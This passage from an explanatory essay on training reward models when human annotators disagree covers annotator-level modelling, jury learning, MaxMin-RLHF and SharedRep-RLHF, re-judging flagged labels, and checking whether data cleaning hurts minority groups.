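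The width of the range is also hard to learn. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. To fix this, they ask whether each response clears a low bar and a high bar. With bars at −1 and 1, a response that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so opinion about that response varies more. The method beat other reward models on four datasets with divided preferences. However, the answers about the bars came from outside reward models and language-model judges, so the estimated spread may partly reflect those models' outputs.

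There is better evidence that some of these ranges match human opinion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compared its model's output with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2 and found that the model produced distributions with several peaks more often when annotators disagreed strongly.

### Modelling annotators and choosing a jury

A range of scores shows that people disagree but not who disagrees. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) predicted each annotator's labels with a shared language model and a small separate output layer per person. They tested this on the hate-speech dataset with 18 annotators mentioned earlier. A majority vote of the predictions had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the majority-label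 model. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes. They scored only 53.5 because some annotators had too few labels.

Sparse data also limited the shared version. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, it beat the majority-label model on two of six emotions. After Davani and colleagues dropped the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it won on four, though by small margins. This excluded about a third of the annotators, whose individual views the method was meant to preserve.

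A deployed model usually has to give one answer, so somebody must still decide how to combine the predictions. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) have the developer state explicitly who should sit on a jury, for instance six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's rating and combines the results. Because it models individuals, two women on the same jury can disagree. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

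When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries to judge whether comments were toxic, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset's mix of annotators would have supplied. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system, which predicts each juror's rating, had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. The ratings were of single comments, but the same idea would work with a reward model for each annotator. Whoever uses this method still has to decide who belongs on the jury, and could use it to exclude people.

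### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule instead of a chosen jury. The paper first shows how a single reward model's treatment of two groups with different tastes changes as one group shrinks.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
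| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the model already did no better than guessing on the minority's labels. A detector that flagged negative margins would have flagged over half of those labels. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also attributes this kind of failure to averaging, although it too used controlled data.

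Their method doesn't need demographic data. It starts with one reward model per assumed group, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's labels, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats. It then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_u(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

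Here $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward model, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In a test with 60 training annotators simulated by GPT-4, the method had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. On one pair of tastes, the resulting language model beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. Ordinary training gave 55.1% and 45.1% when one group outnumbered the other 10 to 1, and 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size. The equal-group result is the fairer comparison because the MaxMin run also used equal groups. The test used only 50 prompts, too few to be confident of a difference that small.

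Training a separate reward model for each group works poorly when a minority is small, as minorities usually are. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that this method needs a minority share of about 20% to approach parity, because a smaller group provides too little data for its own model. Their version uses everyone's labels to learn the features that all groups value, and each group's labels only to learn how that group weights them. It improved win rates by up to 20%.

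Two problems remain even with plenty of data. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to one group's scores fits its labels equally well but can change which group counts as worst off. The rule may also prioritise a group of annotators who consistently prefer detailed burglary advice, so somebody has to decide beforehand which preferences the model should follow. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, takes the opposite approach, using a "minority-aware" method that detects minority preferences to correct them towards those of the general public.

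### One flagged pair from start to finish

For example, a target set with no flattery in it flags an annotator's choice of the warm reply in the "God bless" pair. Neither reply makes a checkable claim, so the choice is a matter of taste, and the next step is to look at the annotator's other choices.

The table gives the probability that the choice of the warm reply was a slip, assuming that annotators slip 20% of the time, the rate implied by the small retest described earlier.

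| What is known beforehand | Chance of preferring the warm reply | Probability of a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Only that 40% of all annotators prefer it | 40% | 27% |
| This annotator usually likes warm replies | 80% | 6% |
| This annotator rarely does | 10% | 69% |

The same label is almost certainly sincere from one person and probably a slip from another. A second judgment from the third annotator is worth paying for. The annotator sees the pair again some weeks later, with the replies in the other order and the first label hidden. They can also choose "no preference" or "both bad", and there is a space for a reason. If they choose the warm reply again, the probability that the first label was a slip falls from 69% to 36%, and choosing it a third time would lower it to 12%. If they switch to the detached reply at the second judgment, the probability rises from 69% to 90%. If the annotator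 is no longer available, the next best source of a second judgment is people who usually agree with them.

| Result of the second judgment | Treatment | Reason to record |
|---|---|---|
| The label contradicts a checkable fact | reverse | error |
| The annotator repeats the choice and gives a relevant reason | keep | disagreement |
| The annotator switches and says the first choice was a mistake | reverse | error |
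| The annotator switches without explanation | give less weight or delete | unstable |
| The annotator has no preference | tie | equal quality |
| Both responses are bad | delete | poor pair |
| The annotator repeats a choice that breaks a written content policy | delete | policy |

The last row separates decisions about values from corrections of errors. An annotator who sincerely prefers the better burglary advice has not made an error, so whoever wrote the policy should take responsibility for deleting that example.

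A developer can do this for a random sample of flags. Three judgments on each of 500 flagged pairs would cost between $150 and $1,050 at the prices given earlier. The developer can then group the remaining flags by type of question and by how surprising the label is for that annotator, and treat each group according to the judgments on sampled pairs of the same kind. Whether this produces better reward models is unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues say the same uncertainty applies to their own consistency checks, and suggest starting with a small set of repeated items.

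### Checking and recording the decision

Before looking at any results, the developer writes down the detector, the threshold, the treatment and the measure of success. Otherwise they could easily try several thresholds and report the one that happened to work. The developer also lists in the plan the groups to compare, whether defined by demographics or by labelling behaviour.

The developer then trains at least three reward models, one on the original data, one on the cleaned data, and one on data with the same number of pairs deleted at random. Training each several times shows how much results vary by chance. Comparing the cleaned data with the random deletions, which PrefCleanBench did not do, shows whether the detector was useful. The final judge should have had no part in the cleaning and, if possible, should not share training data with the detector. At least one version of the test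 has to keep its uncleaned labels, because a model can score better on a cleaned test set simply by agreeing with the detector.

Next come the results for each group. In this invented example, group A supplied 800 of the test labels and group B 200.

| | Labels deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8% | 70% | 75% |
| Group B | 21% | 64% | 52% |
| Everyone | 10.6% | 68.8% | 70.4% |

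Overall accuracy rose, but the cleaned model is now close to guessing for group B. With 200 labels, each of group B's accuracies has a margin of error of about seven points, so accuracies for much smaller groups would give only a rough warning. *APPA* (2026) reports both the average score across groups and the lowest group's score, which would expose this drop. Xu and colleagues also suggest measuring "minority regret", the loss a group suffers compared with having a model trained for it. A fall in group B's accuracy doesn't prove that the cleaning was wrong, since group B's labels may include more random clicks. Asking the same people to judge a sample of group B's deleted examples again would help to distinguish random clicks from real preferences.

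Testing against majority labels hides the loss of legitimate disagreement. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier whose AUC was 0.95 on the usual test but 0.73 on one that properly counted annotators outside the majority.

Finally, the developer keeps the original label of every deleted, reweighted or relabelled pair, along with the annotator's code, the detector's score, any second judgment and the reason for the change. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. Annotator records are more sensitive than court opinions, because many labels from one person can reveal their religion or politics even without a name. Developers can reduce this risk by storing personal details separately, restricting access to individual records and publishing only counts for groups large enough to hide their members. If someone later finds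 that the detector flagged a shared taste as an error, they can restore the original labels and retrain the model.
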